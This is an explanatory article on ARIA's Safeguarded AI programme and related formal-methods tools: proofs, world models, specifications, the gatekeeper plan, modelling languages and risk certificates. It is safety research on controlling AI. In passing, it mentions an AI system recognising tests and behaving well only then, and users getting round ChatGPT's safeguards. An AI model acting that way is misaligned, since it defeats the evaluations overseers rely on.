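# Formal-methods tools from provable-safety programmes such as ARIA's Safeguarded AI

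## What the programmes set out to prove, and what they build now

Formal methods are techniques for describing a system mathematically and proving statements about its behaviour. Engineers have long applied them to aircraft controllers, processors and other parts whose failure has serious consequences. In the 2020s several research programmes set out to extend them to artificial intelligence, in the hope of producing AI systems that come with a checkable proof of their own safety. The main one is Safeguarded AI, run by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK public body that funds ambitious and risky research. The programme has a budget of £59m, according to ARIA's web page *Safeguarded AI*. Nobody has proved a general-purpose AI system safe, and since November 2025 ARIA has no longer organised the programme around a route to such a proof. The programme now mainly builds the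 tools that the proof would have needed: languages for describing systems and stating requirements, software that stores and checks proofs, and interfaces through which people can inspect what AI systems have written.

### What a formal proof about software is

A program that computes the absolute value of a whole number x returns x if x is zero or more, and −x otherwise. A tester would run it on some inputs and check the answers. But a 64-bit number can have about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ values, and testing them all at a billion per second would take roughly 585 years.

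A proof covers every input at once. It needs a specification, a precise statement of which behaviours are acceptable. Here the specification could be that the result is never negative and equals either x or −x. The proof needs only two cases. If x is zero or more, the program returns x, which is not negative. If x is below zero, the program returns −x, which is positive. The result is therefore x or −x in both cases, and never negative. Every whole number falls under one of these cases, so the program meets its specification for all of them.

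This proof is correct, but it can still mislead in two ways. First, a specification can be too weak. If this one had required only that the result is never negative, a program that always returns 0 would pass. Second, the proof is about whole numbers of any size, while a computer typically stores a 64-bit number in the range from −2⁶³ to 2⁶³ − 1. The lowest of these has no positive counterpart, and on most machines negating it gives the same negative number back. On that one input, the real program violates the specification it was proved to meet.

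Proofs about useful software run to thousands of steps, too many to check by eye. Engineers therefore write them in a proof assistant, a program such as Lean or Rocq (formerly Coq), in which each step applies one of a fixed set of logical rules. A small program inside the proof assistant, the kernel, accepts the proof only if every step follows. It rejects a proof with an invalid step whether the proof came from a careful expert or from an AI system whose operators suspect it of cheating.

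This is practical because finding a proof is much harder than checking one. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) compares the search to looking for a needle in a haystack, and says a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough for a checker. That figure is for a minimal checker; the kernels of Lean and Rocq are larger. People can read a few hundred lines, and they don't need to understand the proof or the system it is about.

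They still need to trust the kernel, the compiler that turns the program into machine instructions, the hardware and the stated assumptions. Together these make up the trusted computing base, which is everything that must be correct for a proof to hold in practice. The false assumption about whole numbers in the example above was part of it. A good kernel removes nearly all of the reasoning from the trusted computing base, but the choice of specification and the description of the world remain in it.

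### World model, specification, verifier

Guaranteed safe AI is an attempt to apply this division of labour to AI systems. The name comes from the May 2024 paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Its seventeen authors include David "davidad" Dalrymple, then director of ARIA's programme; Nora Ammann, who later succeeded him; and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

The programmes start from an objection to relying on testing. Tests can show that a system behaves dangerously, but finding no dangerous behaviour is only weak evidence that it is safe. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its safety precautions within a day of release. A sufficiently capable system might also recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then. Dalrymple and colleagues cite bridge-building as a field that got past this stage: about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s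 collapsed within the decade, against fewer than 0.4% per decade once engineers had a theory to work from. The comparison makes their case look a bit stronger than it is, because the load on a bridge is much easier to specify than an AI system's effects on the people around it.

The approach requires a world model, which is a mathematical description of the environment in which the system acts, including what is uncertain about it. It also requires a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier, which checks evidence that the system meets the specification under that model and produces a quantitative guarantee. Ordinary software verification can often do without a world model. The absolute-value program, for example, needed only a rule that relates inputs to outputs. To prove that nobody will come to harm, however, somebody must first describe how the system's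 outputs affect the world.

The authors grade each component by how much safety it would give if it worked.

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | The intuitions of human judges | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, tested against human-made ones | Natural language that a black-box AI system interprets | A standard set of tests |
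| 3 | Causal models that domain experts audit in full | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Randomised tests from a template |
| 4 | Models formally verified against physical laws | Logic at the top, with neural networks standing for human concepts | Black-box fuzzing: an automated tool adapts its inputs to the system's responses |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Parts that AI systems write and people audit | White-box fuzzing, which also uses the system's internal states |
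| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | Sampling that would cover every input if it ran for ever |
| 7 | | Everything that people might want, in all contexts | The same, combined with white-box fuzzing |
| 8 | | | The same, with a formula for how much remains uncovered at any moment |
| 9 | | | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure, including a proof that it is zero |
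| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" holds that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. Level 8 is a search that can stop early and report how much it has left unexplored, not a proof of safety. Developers can therefore get a partial guarantee in several ways. They can prove a narrow property (level 3 specifications are routine in the design of automatic controllers), bound the probability of failure without showing that it is zero, or rely on a model that experts have audited but nobody has derived from physics. They can also mix levels in a single system, with a strict model of its sensors and a looser one of its users. The looser model might list things a person could do, without probabilities, and the specification would have to hold for each of them.

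The grading is rough in places. For instance, the paper puts hand-built engineering models at level 4 or 5, which is hard to reconcile with its description of level 4 as models verified against physical law.

A calculation in the same work shows how errors in the world model weaken the guarantee from a proof. If a valid proof covers n steps of operation, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, the real system satisfies its specification with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over a thousand steps, this lower bound is 99.9% when ε is one in a million, but about 37% when ε is one in a thousand.

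Dalrymple and colleagues give three answers to the objection that the world is too complicated to model accurately enough. First, the model can include its own uncertainty, which then weakens the guarantee by the right amount. Second, an AI system that can carry out elaborate dangerous plans must be predicting the world well, so accurate models must be possible. Third, every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and building a world model means writing them down. The third answer seems right, but it supports only writing assumptions down and does not show that the resulting bound will be tight enough to use. The second shows at most that a good model could exist inside a machine, whereas the approach needs one that people can audit.

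### The gatekeeper plan

ARIA's programme set out to build the whole arrangement. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, February 2024), its founding thesis, proposed a "gatekeeper", a workflow that lets an AI system act only if the system has a checked guarantee.

It would have started from a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day) and trained copies of it for different jobs. Some copies, of roughly human-level ability, would talk to scientists and stakeholders, read papers and data, and propose amendments to a shared mathematical model and a shared specification. People would review every amendment. A separate training process would turn another copy into the autonomous system that would do the actual work, and make proofs about it easier to find. Further copies would search for a proof that, for every initial condition in a large, possibly infinite set of plausible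 ones, the probability of an unsafe course of events stays below some fixed percentage. Before anyone deployed the system, a formally verified proof checker would examine the resulting certificate, a mathematical object that is easy to check and whose existence implies that the property holds.

The programme had three technical areas, each meant to answer a doubt that Dalrymple expected. Sceptics might think that nobody can formally specify safety in the real world, so one area would build modelling languages and a proof checker. They might think that a provably safe system could never compete economically, so a machine-learning area would train one that beat uncertified rivals in simulation. Or they might think that no organisation would adopt such a system, so an applications area would use it for real tasks, perhaps balancing an electricity grid or planning clinical trials.

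Dalrymple's underlying political hope was for a scientific consensus that the world could limit its use of superhuman AI to systems with quantitative guarantees until it had built defences against uncontrolled AI. He thought states and companies might agree to this if the wait was shorter than 15 years and the restricted systems delivered more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted ones. Under those conditions, cooperation becomes an equilibrium in his simplified game-theoretic model, meaning that no player gains by defecting alone.

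The plan called for the modelling languages and the checker to be open source, partly because rival powers would need to check certificates from each other's systems. The machine-learning work was to happen in a secure environment under strict confidentiality, because Dalrymple thought its success would make misuse of AI substantially easier.

### The pivot of November 2025

ARIA dropped the secret part of the programme, the machine-learning work, for which it had planned to give £18m, about three tenths of the budget, to a single non-profit. Up to five teams received funding for three and a half months to develop full proposals, and the call for the main grant, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), is dated 25 June. For comparison, the theory strand had up to £3.5m for its first year, across 10 to 16 awards, according to Innovate UK KTN's *Safeguarded AI*.

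In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview from 28 November, Dalrymple described how the £18m grant ended. Shortly before applications closed, he told colleagues that he would more likely than not select no winner, because he now expected ordinary frontier models to gain many of the capabilities the grant was meant to develop soon, even without it. ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?", which Dalrymple had not realised was an option. The chief executive agreed to stop the grant on a call.

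ARIA changed the applications area next. It announced on an earlier version of its *Safeguarded AI* programme page that it would not run a planned second round of projects on cyber-physical systems, in which software controls or plans physical processes. Existing projects would run to their scheduled end. The team on one of them, which covered pharmaceutical supply chains, had by then interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of how the chains work. New funding would go mainly to cybersecurity.

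By the end of April 2026 Dalrymple had handed the programme to Ammann, its technical specialist since before the launch, and become a technical adviser. The handover may have been routine, since ARIA's programme directors typically serve three years (*Term-limited by design*, ARIA, 2026) and Dalrymple had served almost that long. In May 2026 Ammann published a new thesis in *Safeguarded AI*, which moved the £18m to tooling and gave two reasons for the change.

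One reason, which explains a good part of the decision, is that AI progressed faster than ARIA had expected. If general-purpose models learn to write mathematical models and find proofs, a public agency has little reason to pay for specialised ones. Faster progress is a weaker reason not to fund the training process that was meant to make an AI system easy to verify. AI companies have no obvious commercial reason to build that, and Dalrymple spoke of "many" of the capabilities, not all, arriving by default. Ammann keeps neural controllers within the scope of the theory work, but verifying them no longer has a dedicated grant.

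The other reason, which Ammann gives in a single sentence, is that a timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA was more explicit about a related problem when it announced the change to the applications area. It said its original plan was based on the assumption that high-risk AI with both civilian and harmful uses might not become openly available, which had proved false. A gatekeeper protects the public only from the systems behind it, so if anyone can obtain a comparable model without one, the protection depends on people choosing to use a gatekeeper. Hardening the targets helps whether or not the attacker is party to an agreement, which is roughly why Ammann speaks of "societal resilience" where Dalrymple had spoken of a global consensus.

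### Components as the product

In the 2024 plan, the modelling languages and the proof checker were infrastructure for a gatekeeper. They are now the programme's main output, an open-source "mathematical assurance toolkit" for AI agents and the people who supervise them.

The target of the proofs has also changed. The gatekeeper was meant to prove that an AI system controlling something in a given environment would rarely cause harm. Ammann mostly wants to verify what AI systems produce, such as code, chip designs and cryptographic components. A proof that code is correct is useful even if the system that wrote it is untrustworthy, but it doesn't establish whether that system is safe.

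It is also much easier to get. One example in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* is translating a program from one language to another. The specification is that the new program does the same as the old one and lacks certain kinds of security flaw. The world model consists only of some constraints on the inputs and a threat model, which is a description of what an attacker can and cannot do. It doesn't have to cover human physiology or the economy. ARIA's move towards software therefore took it to the area that depends least on the world model, the most doubtful of the three components. In November 2025, Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids and water systems.

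The programme has run since mid-2024 and is due to end at the close of 2027. As of May 2026 ARIA had committed all the tooling money and still had some to allocate for applications. Tooling has four strands:

- **Theory** works on what formal languages can describe, from software to systems that mix continuous physics, chance and neural networks.
- **Infrastructure** works on storing, searching and checking formal material when AI agents produce it in bulk.
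- **Interaction** works on how people and AI systems write and review specifications together. As proofs become cheap, Ammann argues, trust comes to rest on the specifications and assumptions, and people have to audit those with care.
- **Sociotechnical integration** works on who decides what risk is acceptable, and on how a regulator or another company can rely on a proof that it did not produce.

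Applications form the other technical area, with cybersecurity first and a funding call open for verified security software.

ARIA renumbered these areas, so descriptive names are clearer than numbers. In papers from before the pivot, "Technical Area 2" means the machine-learning work that was later cancelled. In the May 2026 thesis, it means applications, which were previously Technical Area 3. The sociotechnical strand was under machine learning in the 2024 thesis, but ARIA (2025) already listed it with the tools, so it survived the cancellation.

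Other organisations and researchers also work in this field. Kathleen Fisher, ARIA's chief executive since the pivot, earlier led HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA that demonstrated formally verified software withstanding attack. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who both contributed to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, have proposed that engineers start with simple hardware devices, prove properties of them down to the level of physics, and then combine them into larger systems. Their nearer-term examples include DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that provably stop working outside a permitted area. Two non-profit organisations work on narrower parts of the problem. Atlas Computing concentrates on tools that help people write specifications and check that the specifications say what they intended. The Beneficial AI Foundation, with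 which Tegmark works, concentrates on AI systems that write programs together with their proofs.

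## Languages for modelling systems and stating safety requirements

Proving something about a power grid or an epidemic requires first describing it in a language that a computer can reason about. Many such languages exist, and each suits some kinds of behaviour better than others. A grid has switches that are open or closed, currents that vary continuously, and storms that bring down lines at random. Differential equations describe the currents well but are awkward for the switches. A Markov chain, which lists the states a system can be in and the probability of moving from one to another, can represent random failures, but continuous quantities usually have to be divided into steps. Epidemics have the same mixture of behaviour, since individuals catch a disease by chance, large populations change almost smoothly, and a government closes schools on a particular day. In a supply chain, goods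 move in batches and wait in queues while the temperature inside a lorry drifts.

Some languages combine two of these. Hybrid automata, for instance, switch between sets of differential equations. But each combination leaves something out, and specialists in one language often don't know the others. Dalrymple's April 2024 call for theory projects lists more than twenty kinds of model that a single language should ideally express, including large language models treated as probabilistic programs. It also specifies three kinds of uncertainty that a model should be able to include: chance with known probabilities, open choices to which nobody can assign a probability, and processes that may never produce a result.

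### One base for many languages

Researchers in the theory strand are looking for a common base for defining all these languages. Ammann is betting on category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies objects, the arrows between them and how the arrows combine. In a model of an epidemic, the objects might be groups of people and the arrows the processes that move people between them. In a program, the objects might be data types and the arrows functions. Circuit diagrams, flow charts and graphs all consist of things connected according to rules, so the same mathematics can describe all of them, with a different set of rules for each language.

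These languages are mainly meant to support composition, which means building a model of a large system from models of its parts, so that the behaviour of the whole follows from the parts and their connections. In his call, Dalrymple asks for three ways to do this. A system can switch between models, as a grid does between normal running and a blackout. Systems can run side by side and have the same values for whatever they share, like two regions joined by a power line. Or the result of one model can set a number in another, such as when a weather model supplies the failure rate of a power line.

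Double categorical systems theory is an attempt to give one general account of how systems of all kinds are built from smaller ones. David Jaz Myers leads the project on it at Topos Research UK, one of 22 theory projects on ARIA's list. A double category has two kinds of arrow, where an ordinary category has one, along with squares that relate them. In systems theory, one kind of arrow connects systems, as when a modeller attaches a generator to a grid. The other compares systems, as when a short formula stands in for a detailed model of the same generator. A square expresses that a comparison still holds after the systems are connected to others. For example, if the formula is a faithful stand-in for the detailed generator model, then the grid model with the formula in it is a faithful stand-in for the grid model with the detailed generator.

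Using stand-ins for the parts of a large system would let engineers prove things about the system without analysing every part in full detail at once. This works best when the stand-ins are exact. Otherwise, small errors in many parts can add up to a large error in the whole, and the call includes a separate request for ways to bound them.

Dalrymple also acknowledges a trade-off in the call, writing that ARIA is "more concerned with description length than computational complexity". A short description can define a system far too large to analyse, as the example below shows. The strand is meant to produce a single, dissertation-length definition of the languages. The call scheduled the second phase of theory funding to end in September 2026, and in May 2026 Ammann still described the definition as a programme aim.

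### Drawing a model in CatColab

CatColab, a web application from the Topos Institute, is the easiest place to see these ideas in use. The institute's *CatColab v0.4* (2026) describes the January 2026 version.

A user first chooses a logic, which fixes the kinds of object and arrow that a diagram may contain. One logic is for causal loop diagrams, whose arrows are marked plus or minus to show that one quantity raises or lowers another. Another is for Petri nets, which consist of places that hold tokens and transitions that take tokens from some places and put tokens in others.

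The next step is to draw the model. A simple infection model is a Petri net with three places: S for people who are susceptible, I for people who are infected, and R for people who have recovered. Each person is a token. The infection transition takes one token from S and one from I and puts two in I, which modellers write as S + I → 2I. Recovery takes a token from I and puts one in R, or I → R. (Topos Institute's own example is bigger, and shows how a bacterium breaks glucose down into lactate.)

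The user then opens an analysis beside the diagram. CatColab can turn the net into differential equations by the law of mass action, under which each transition happens at a rate proportional to the product of the amounts it consumes. If β is the rate of infection and γ the rate of recovery, the equations are:

- dS/dt = −βSI, because people leave S when they catch the infection;
- dI/dt = βSI − γI, because the same people enter I and later leave it;
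- dR/dt = γI, because everyone who leaves I enters R.

Modellers can also use the same net to run a random simulation that follows individual tokens, and to check whether the system could ever reach a given arrangement of tokens. Since all three analyses start from one diagram, a modeller who adds a transition doesn't have to correct the equations separately.

Users can combine models with the Instantiate command, which imports an existing model and matches its variables to those of a larger one. Topos Institute's demonstration starts from a predator–prey diagram in which prey increase the number of predators and predators reduce the number of prey. Importing this diagram twice, once for foxes and rabbits and once for rabbits and grass, gives a food chain in which rabbits are the prey in the first copy and the predators in the second.

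In January 2026, Instantiate worked only for what the developers call discrete theories, the simplest class of logics. Petri nets probably fell outside that class, so a user extending the infection model would have had to redraw it as one larger net. Topos Institute was working on the harder cases.

### An epidemic with a limit on risk

Suppose another team has a model of vaccination with two places, S and V, and one transition, S → V, at rate ν. Gluing it to the infection model means declaring that the two S places are the same. The equations for I and R don't change. The equation for S now has a term from each model, dS/dt = −βSI − νS, and the equation for V is dV/dt = νS. Nobody has to derive the joint equations from scratch, because each transition contributes its own terms in any model that includes it.

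The mathematics doesn't guarantee that the gluing makes sense, though. If the vaccination team's S meant "everyone not yet vaccinated", it would include people who have already had the disease, and the joint model would be wrong even though every step in building it was valid.

Once its parameters have values, the model can be used to state a safety requirement. For example, a town has 10,000 people, ten of whom are infected at the start. One infected person in a fully susceptible town infects 0.3 others per day (so β is 0.00003), and people stay infected for ten days on average (so γ is 0.1). Two per cent of infected people need a hospital bed, and the town has 50 beds. A probabilistic specification could require the probability of needing more than 50 beds at any time in the next 30 days to be at most 1%. In the notation of probabilistic model checkers, this is P≤0.01 [F≤30 "over capacity"],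 where F means "at some time in the future".

Without vaccination, the differential equations give about 2,050 infected people on day 30, who need 41 beds. Demand passes 50 beds two or three days later and peaks at about 60 on day 38. The town would therefore meet the specification if the epidemic followed this average course, but with only ten people infected at the start, chance events in the first days can bring the whole epidemic forward. A standard approximation for that random early phase puts the probability of exceeding 50 beds within 30 days at roughly 9%, so the town fails the specification by a wide margin. If health workers vaccinate 1% of the remaining susceptible people each day, and the vaccine works at once, average demand on day 30 falls to about 17 beds and the risk drops far below 1%.

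Ammann also wants to express specifications relative to doing nothing, for example as a limit on how much an action may add to the probability of harm. Setting ν to zero in the joint model gives the world without vaccination for comparison. A relative limit is useful when no plan can meet an absolute one. If infected people already needed more than 50 beds on the first day, an AI system bound by the absolute limit could not recommend any plan, even though vaccination would still prevent infections. But a relative limit can be too weak, because doing nothing always satisfies it, even in the original example, where doing nothing leaves a 9% risk that the town could easily have removed.

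A simulation only estimates these probabilities, while a probabilistic model checker calculates them from the model's states. The size of the joint model is therefore a problem for the model checker. The infection model has about 50 million states, one for each way of dividing 10,000 people among S, I and R. Adding the place V takes only one more line in the description but raises the number of states to about 167 billion.

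### Linked stochastic models in ULTIMATE

One way round this is to keep the models separate and pass only a few numbers between them. ULTIMATE, an open-source tool from an ARIA-funded project at the University of York, does this. Calinescu, Getir Yaman and colleagues (2025) say in *Verification and External Parameter Inference for Stochastic World Models* that existing model checkers could not handle linked models of several different types.

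Their main example is a robot arm that helps a person with limited mobility to put on a coat. It takes four models:

- A continuous-time Markov chain describes how the robot picks up the coat, and gives the probability that it succeeds within 90 seconds.
- A second chain, which moves in discrete steps, describes the software that watches whether the person is all right. The software has a fast classifier and a slower, more accurate one.
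- A third chain describes the controller that decides how often to use each classifier.
- The last model covers the dressing itself, where the robot chooses between moving slowly and moving fast without knowing for certain how the person is.

The user states which results of one model become parameters of another, and supplies data or expert estimates for parameters that come from outside the models. ULTIMATE then computes an order in which to solve the models. The models in this example form a loop, because the controller's choices depend on the accuracy of the monitoring, which in turn depends on those choices. ULTIMATE handles such loops by turning each dependency into an equation and solving the equations together. If it can't obtain these equations, it searches numerically for mutually consistent values.

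| Case study | Linked models | Example of a question | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dressing robot | Four, with a loop | How low can the probability of failure be? | 3.1 s |
| Motion sensor and smart lighting | Two, in a loop | How likely is the sensor to detect a large object? | 2.3 s |
| Fleet of mobile robots | One per robot and one for the human supervisor | How many robots will fail on average? | 0.03 s |
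| Currency-trading software and the power manager of its hard disk | Two, in a loop | How long will a transaction workflow take? | 1.5 s |
| Two robots crossing a 7 × 7 grid | Two | How likely are they to arrive without a collision? | 2.6 s |

Calinescu and colleagues measured these times on a laptop. The times suggest that linking different kinds of model need not take much computation when the models are small, as these are. The team built the case studies itself, partly from models in earlier papers, and says more experiments are needed to show that the tool works on other systems.

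Exchanging only summary numbers also loses information. The motion sensor works better in bright light, and the lights respond to the sensor, but the sensor's model receives only the average share of an hour that the lights spend at each level. So it can't represent how a detection a minute ago has made the room brighter now. Infection and vaccination also interact from moment to moment, through the number of susceptible people, so averages would be a poor substitute for gluing the two S places. The paper's proof that the algorithm is correct assumes that every engine it calls returns the right answer, but in the trading example one of those engines is a numerical search that produces an estimate.

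### When nobody knows the probabilities

These calculations use a single number for each parameter, and a small error in one can change the results greatly. If an infected person in the example town infects 0.35 others per day instead of 0.30, the average epidemic without vaccination fills the hospital on day 25, and the probability of exceeding capacity within 30 days rises from about 9% to about 98%.

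Early in an epidemic, officials might know only that the figure lies between 0.30 and 0.35. Any single probability distribution they chose over that range would be made up. Imprecise probability keeps the whole range and works with a set of distributions, and a specification has to hold for every one of them. The vaccination plan passes this stricter test because it keeps the risk below 1% at both ends of the range.

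*Compositional imprecise probability* (Liell-Cock and Staton, 2024) shows why sets of distributions are hard to compose, using two small programs. Each program outputs red, green or blue, using a fair coin flip and draws from urns that hold balls marked "true" and "false" in unknown proportions.

One program draws a ball marked true or false from a single urn and flips a fair coin. If the ball is true, the program outputs red regardless of the coin. If the ball is false, it outputs green for heads and blue for tails. Green and blue are therefore equally likely, whatever the urn contains.

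The other program has two urns and uses one for heads and the other for tails. The heads urn might contain only true balls and the tails urn only false ones, which would make red and blue equally likely and green impossible. The one-urn program cannot produce this distribution, so the two programs describe different sets of distributions.

Yet a few harmless-looking rules turn one program into the other. If two steps don't depend on each other, their order shouldn't matter, so the single draw can move to after the coin flip. A draw just before a choice between two branches should be the same as a draw at the start of each branch, so the draw can move into both branches, only one of which will run. Renaming the result in one branch changes nothing, and neither does adding a draw that the program ignores. Moving the draws back to the front then leaves two draws, from two urns. Programmers and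 mathematicians rely on these rules whenever they rearrange a model or build one from parts, so giving them up would make that work harder. But in a language that keeps them, a program with one shared unknown is equivalent to a program with two separate ones.

Liell-Cock and Staton solve this by naming every unknown. Two draws come from the same urn exactly when they have the same name, so the rules no longer turn one program into the other. Names in two joined models stay separate unless the modeller deliberately matches them. They prove that this gives bounds at least as tight as those from the usual method of combining sets of distributions, and that adding any further equations between programs would treat different sets as equal or break composition.

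Whether unknowns are shared or separate matters for safety. Two neighbouring towns that face the same virus share one unknown infection rate. Treating it as two unknowns adds scenarios that can't happen, such as a fast virus in one town and a slow one in the other, and the resulting risk limit may rule out good plans. The opposite mistake, treating two separate unknowns as one, is worse because it leaves out scenarios that can happen, which makes the guarantee stronger than is justified.

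The paper's language is deliberately minimal. It has no loops or recursion, and each urn allows only one draw, so a program can't learn about an unknown from repeated observations. A real epidemic model would need loops or recursion, and would need to learn from repeated observations. Staton leads one of the active theory projects, on categorical probability, which may extend the language.

### What the industrial projects produced

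ARIA originally planned to fund applications last. After feedback that the tools might not apply to anything, it moved the first applications call from last to second so that industrial teams could shape the requirements early (ARIA, *Safeguarded AI V1.2*, 2024). ARIA's later call invited proposals in areas including energy networks, telecommunications and clinical trials, before the pivot changed its scope.

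HASH, a software company, led the project on chemical and biopharmaceutical supply chains with computer scientists at Oxford. The team held more than a hundred interviews with people from over 40 companies, according to HASH's *Towards Self-healing Supply Chains*. HASH's *Safeguarded AI for Supply Chains* (2025) reports that the team based its models on a library of supply-chain processes, such as deciding how much safety stock to hold, introducing a new product, and handling a shipment that has got too warm.

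Petri nets suit this work because goods, batches and paperwork can all be tokens. Adrián Puerto Aubel, the Oxford team's specialist in them, also points to process mining, a set of methods for deriving such nets automatically from a company's records. But HASH found that the records often leave out important information. Planners keep much of their decision logic in their heads, including when they may bend a rule, and use spreadsheets to connect separate software systems. HASH's chief executive, Dei Vilkinsons, says in an ARIA interview (*HASH*, 2026) that a process that looks like ten steps on a chart may really have 50 steps and 20 branches. Modellers need to get this knowledge from people, whichever language they write it in.

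The team also created synthetic supply-chain data for testing. Such data can show whether software runs properly, but it is weak evidence that a model is right, because the data and the model both reflect the same experts' understanding. The strongest test would be a company using one of the models for real decisions. HASH has been running pilots, but in June 2026 Vilkinsons still named the move "from technical foundations into real-world applications" as the goal for the following year.

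The project's most useful results for the programme so far are probably the process library and the evidence about obstacles. Large companies differ widely in their appetite for AI and are slow to change how they work. Ciaran Morinan, HASH's chief technology officer, says that even people within the programme used words such as "model" and "specification" to mean completely different things and took a while to notice.

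### Who uses the tools, and whether they are too abstract

The mathematics could keep users away, and some of the best evidence for this concern comes from the people building the tools. In the announcement of a 2024 Topos Institute talk, *What is it like to be a lax double functor?*, the speaker says of a structure already in an experimental version of CatColab that "probably only two people know what those are, yet". Dalrymple's call also invited applications from makers of videos and tutorials who could explain the programme's "more arcane" concepts to engineers.

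Users, however, may not need the mathematics. Topos Institute says people can draw Petri nets in CatColab without caring about the underlying category theory. Ammann takes the relational database, which Edgar Codd described mathematically in 1970, as the example to follow. Millions of people have since queried databases in SQL, which grew out of Codd's work, and few of them have read the theory. Ammann also expects AI agents to be the heaviest users of the new languages. The difficulty of learning to write models would then matter less, although someone must still understand a model well enough to audit it.

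Experience with epidemic modelling is encouraging but limited. Topos Institute's *Collaborative Modelling* describes StockFlow.jl, a software library for the kinds of diagrams epidemiologists already draw, and ModelCollab, a web interface for composing them. The institute built both with the University of Saskatchewan and UC Riverside. In January 2026 it helped organise a workshop on formal modelling in global health. Drawing on the workshop, Hosgood (2026) argues in *Why build a categorical model?* that building a categorical model is "useful and also complex" and that the right tools make it considerably easier. He lists as an open question how such models can help people understand work outside their own field, which is a major purpose of composition.

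| Work | Form | Users and developers |
|---|---|---|
| CatColab | Public web application, still at an early stage | Topos Institute, which began consulting experts in other fields in 2026 |
| StockFlow.jl and ModelCollab | Software library and web interface | Topos Institute and its two university partners |
| ULTIMATE | Open-source program | The York team, in its own case studies |
| Petrinaut | Editor and simulator for Petri nets that runs in a browser | HASH, which says it feeds into ARIA's toolkit |
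| Named unknowns for imprecise probability | Published theory | Researchers |
| Double categorical systems theory | Mathematical theory | Researchers |
| ARIA's common modelling language | Planned reference definition | Nobody yet |

HASH also supplies database software that it developed before the programme. PRISM and Storm, the probabilistic model checkers that ULTIMATE calls, are older still and have the most established users. They come from decades of research outside ARIA, and one of PRISM's creators, David Parker, is on HASH's Oxford team.

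The SQL comparison answers the worry about difficulty fairly well, but it leaves open whether the categorical base is worth the effort. ULTIMATE links several kinds of model in PRISM's ordinary notation, without requiring a new foundation. To be worthwhile, the categorical base has to do something that such tools can't, most obviously let models share changing quantities and still give trustworthy bounds. *More Flexible Interfaces for Specifying Simulations of Systems in CatColab* (Cuffaro, 2026) describes ongoing work in that direction, which aims to connect CatColab to Decapodes, a program for physical systems described by differential equations. A convincing test would be for outside specialists to build a model from parts made by different teams, then use it to make a better decision than their existing tools would have allowed.

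## Certificates that a controller stays within a risk limit

To calculate the risk in the vaccination model, a probabilistic model checker would have to handle about 167 billion states. A model with continuous quantities has infinitely many states, so no program can check them one by one. A certificate avoids this calculation. It is typically a function that assigns each state a number, chosen so that a few simple properties of the numbers imply an upper limit on the risk. The gatekeeper plan depended on such certificates.

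### Why certificates are easier to check than to find

Calculating a risk directly means following a system through all its possible futures, which may last for years and branch at every step. A certificate is a function that assigns a number to each state and meets conditions that concern only one step at a time. The checker compares each state's number with the numbers for the states that can come next. A general theorem extends the conclusion to runs of any length.

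Finding the function is harder, because there are infinitely many candidates, nearly all of them fail, and no general method quickly finds one that works. Ammann wants to leave the search to AI, since people only have to trust the check, as with proofs in a proof assistant.

Lyapunov functions, which date from 1892, are the oldest certificates of this type. The energy of a marble in a bowl is a simple example. It is zero when the marble lies still at the bottom and positive otherwise, and with friction it never rises. A marble that starts low in the bowl therefore can't climb out, which we can tell without solving its equations of motion. Mattenet and Jungers (2023) stress in *A categorical view on the converse Lyapunov theorem* that, conversely, a stable system always has a Lyapunov function. However, knowing that the function exists isn't enough to identify it.

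Barrier functions are for systems that must avoid unsafe states but don't have to settle into a particular state. Ames, Moeller and Tabuada (2025) describe them in *Categorical Lyapunov Theory I* as "Lyapunov-like" functions for showing that a system never leaves a given set. A typical barrier function is at most zero in every starting state and positive in every unsafe one, and it can't rise above zero as the system moves. For a car approaching a wall, the function could be the braking distance minus the distance to the wall. If the controller brakes fully whenever this reaches zero, the car stops in time.

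When chance is involved, a useful function may rise on an unlucky step. A supermartingale is a function whose average next value is never higher than its current value. The name comes from the theory of gambling, where a player's money is a supermartingale in any game that is fair or favours the house.

### The rule for a risk bound

Abate, Giacobbe and Roy (2025), in *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates*, build on a rule for turning such a function into a limit on risk. Call the function V. It has to meet three conditions:

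- V is never negative.
- V is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
- From every safe state, the average of V after the next step is no higher than V now.

The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most the value of V at the start.

To see why, suppose the system freezes the moment it becomes unsafe. The average of V over all possible runs then never exceeds its starting value. If 5% of runs have become unsafe by some step, V is at least 1 in those runs and at least 0 in the others, so its average is at least 0.05, and V must have been at least 0.05 at the start. This argument works for any step, so the limit holds indefinitely.

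Take a tank whose level is a whole number from 0 to 10. At each step the level rises by one with probability 0.4 and falls by one with probability 0.6. It starts at 2. If it reaches 0 the tank is safe for good, and if it reaches 10 the tank overflows. A suitable function is

V(k) = (1.5ᵏ − 1) / (1.5¹⁰ − 1),

where k is the level and 1.5 is 0.6 divided by 0.4. V is 0 at level 0, 1 at level 10, and between the two elsewhere, so it meets the first two conditions. For the third, the average of 1.5ᵏ after one step is 0.4 × 1.5ᵏ⁺¹ + 0.6 × 1.5ᵏ⁻¹. This equals 0.6 × 1.5ᵏ + 0.4 × 1.5ᵏ, which is 1.5ᵏ again. V therefore stays level on average, and the risk of an overflow is at most V(2) = 1.25/56.67, or about 2.2%.

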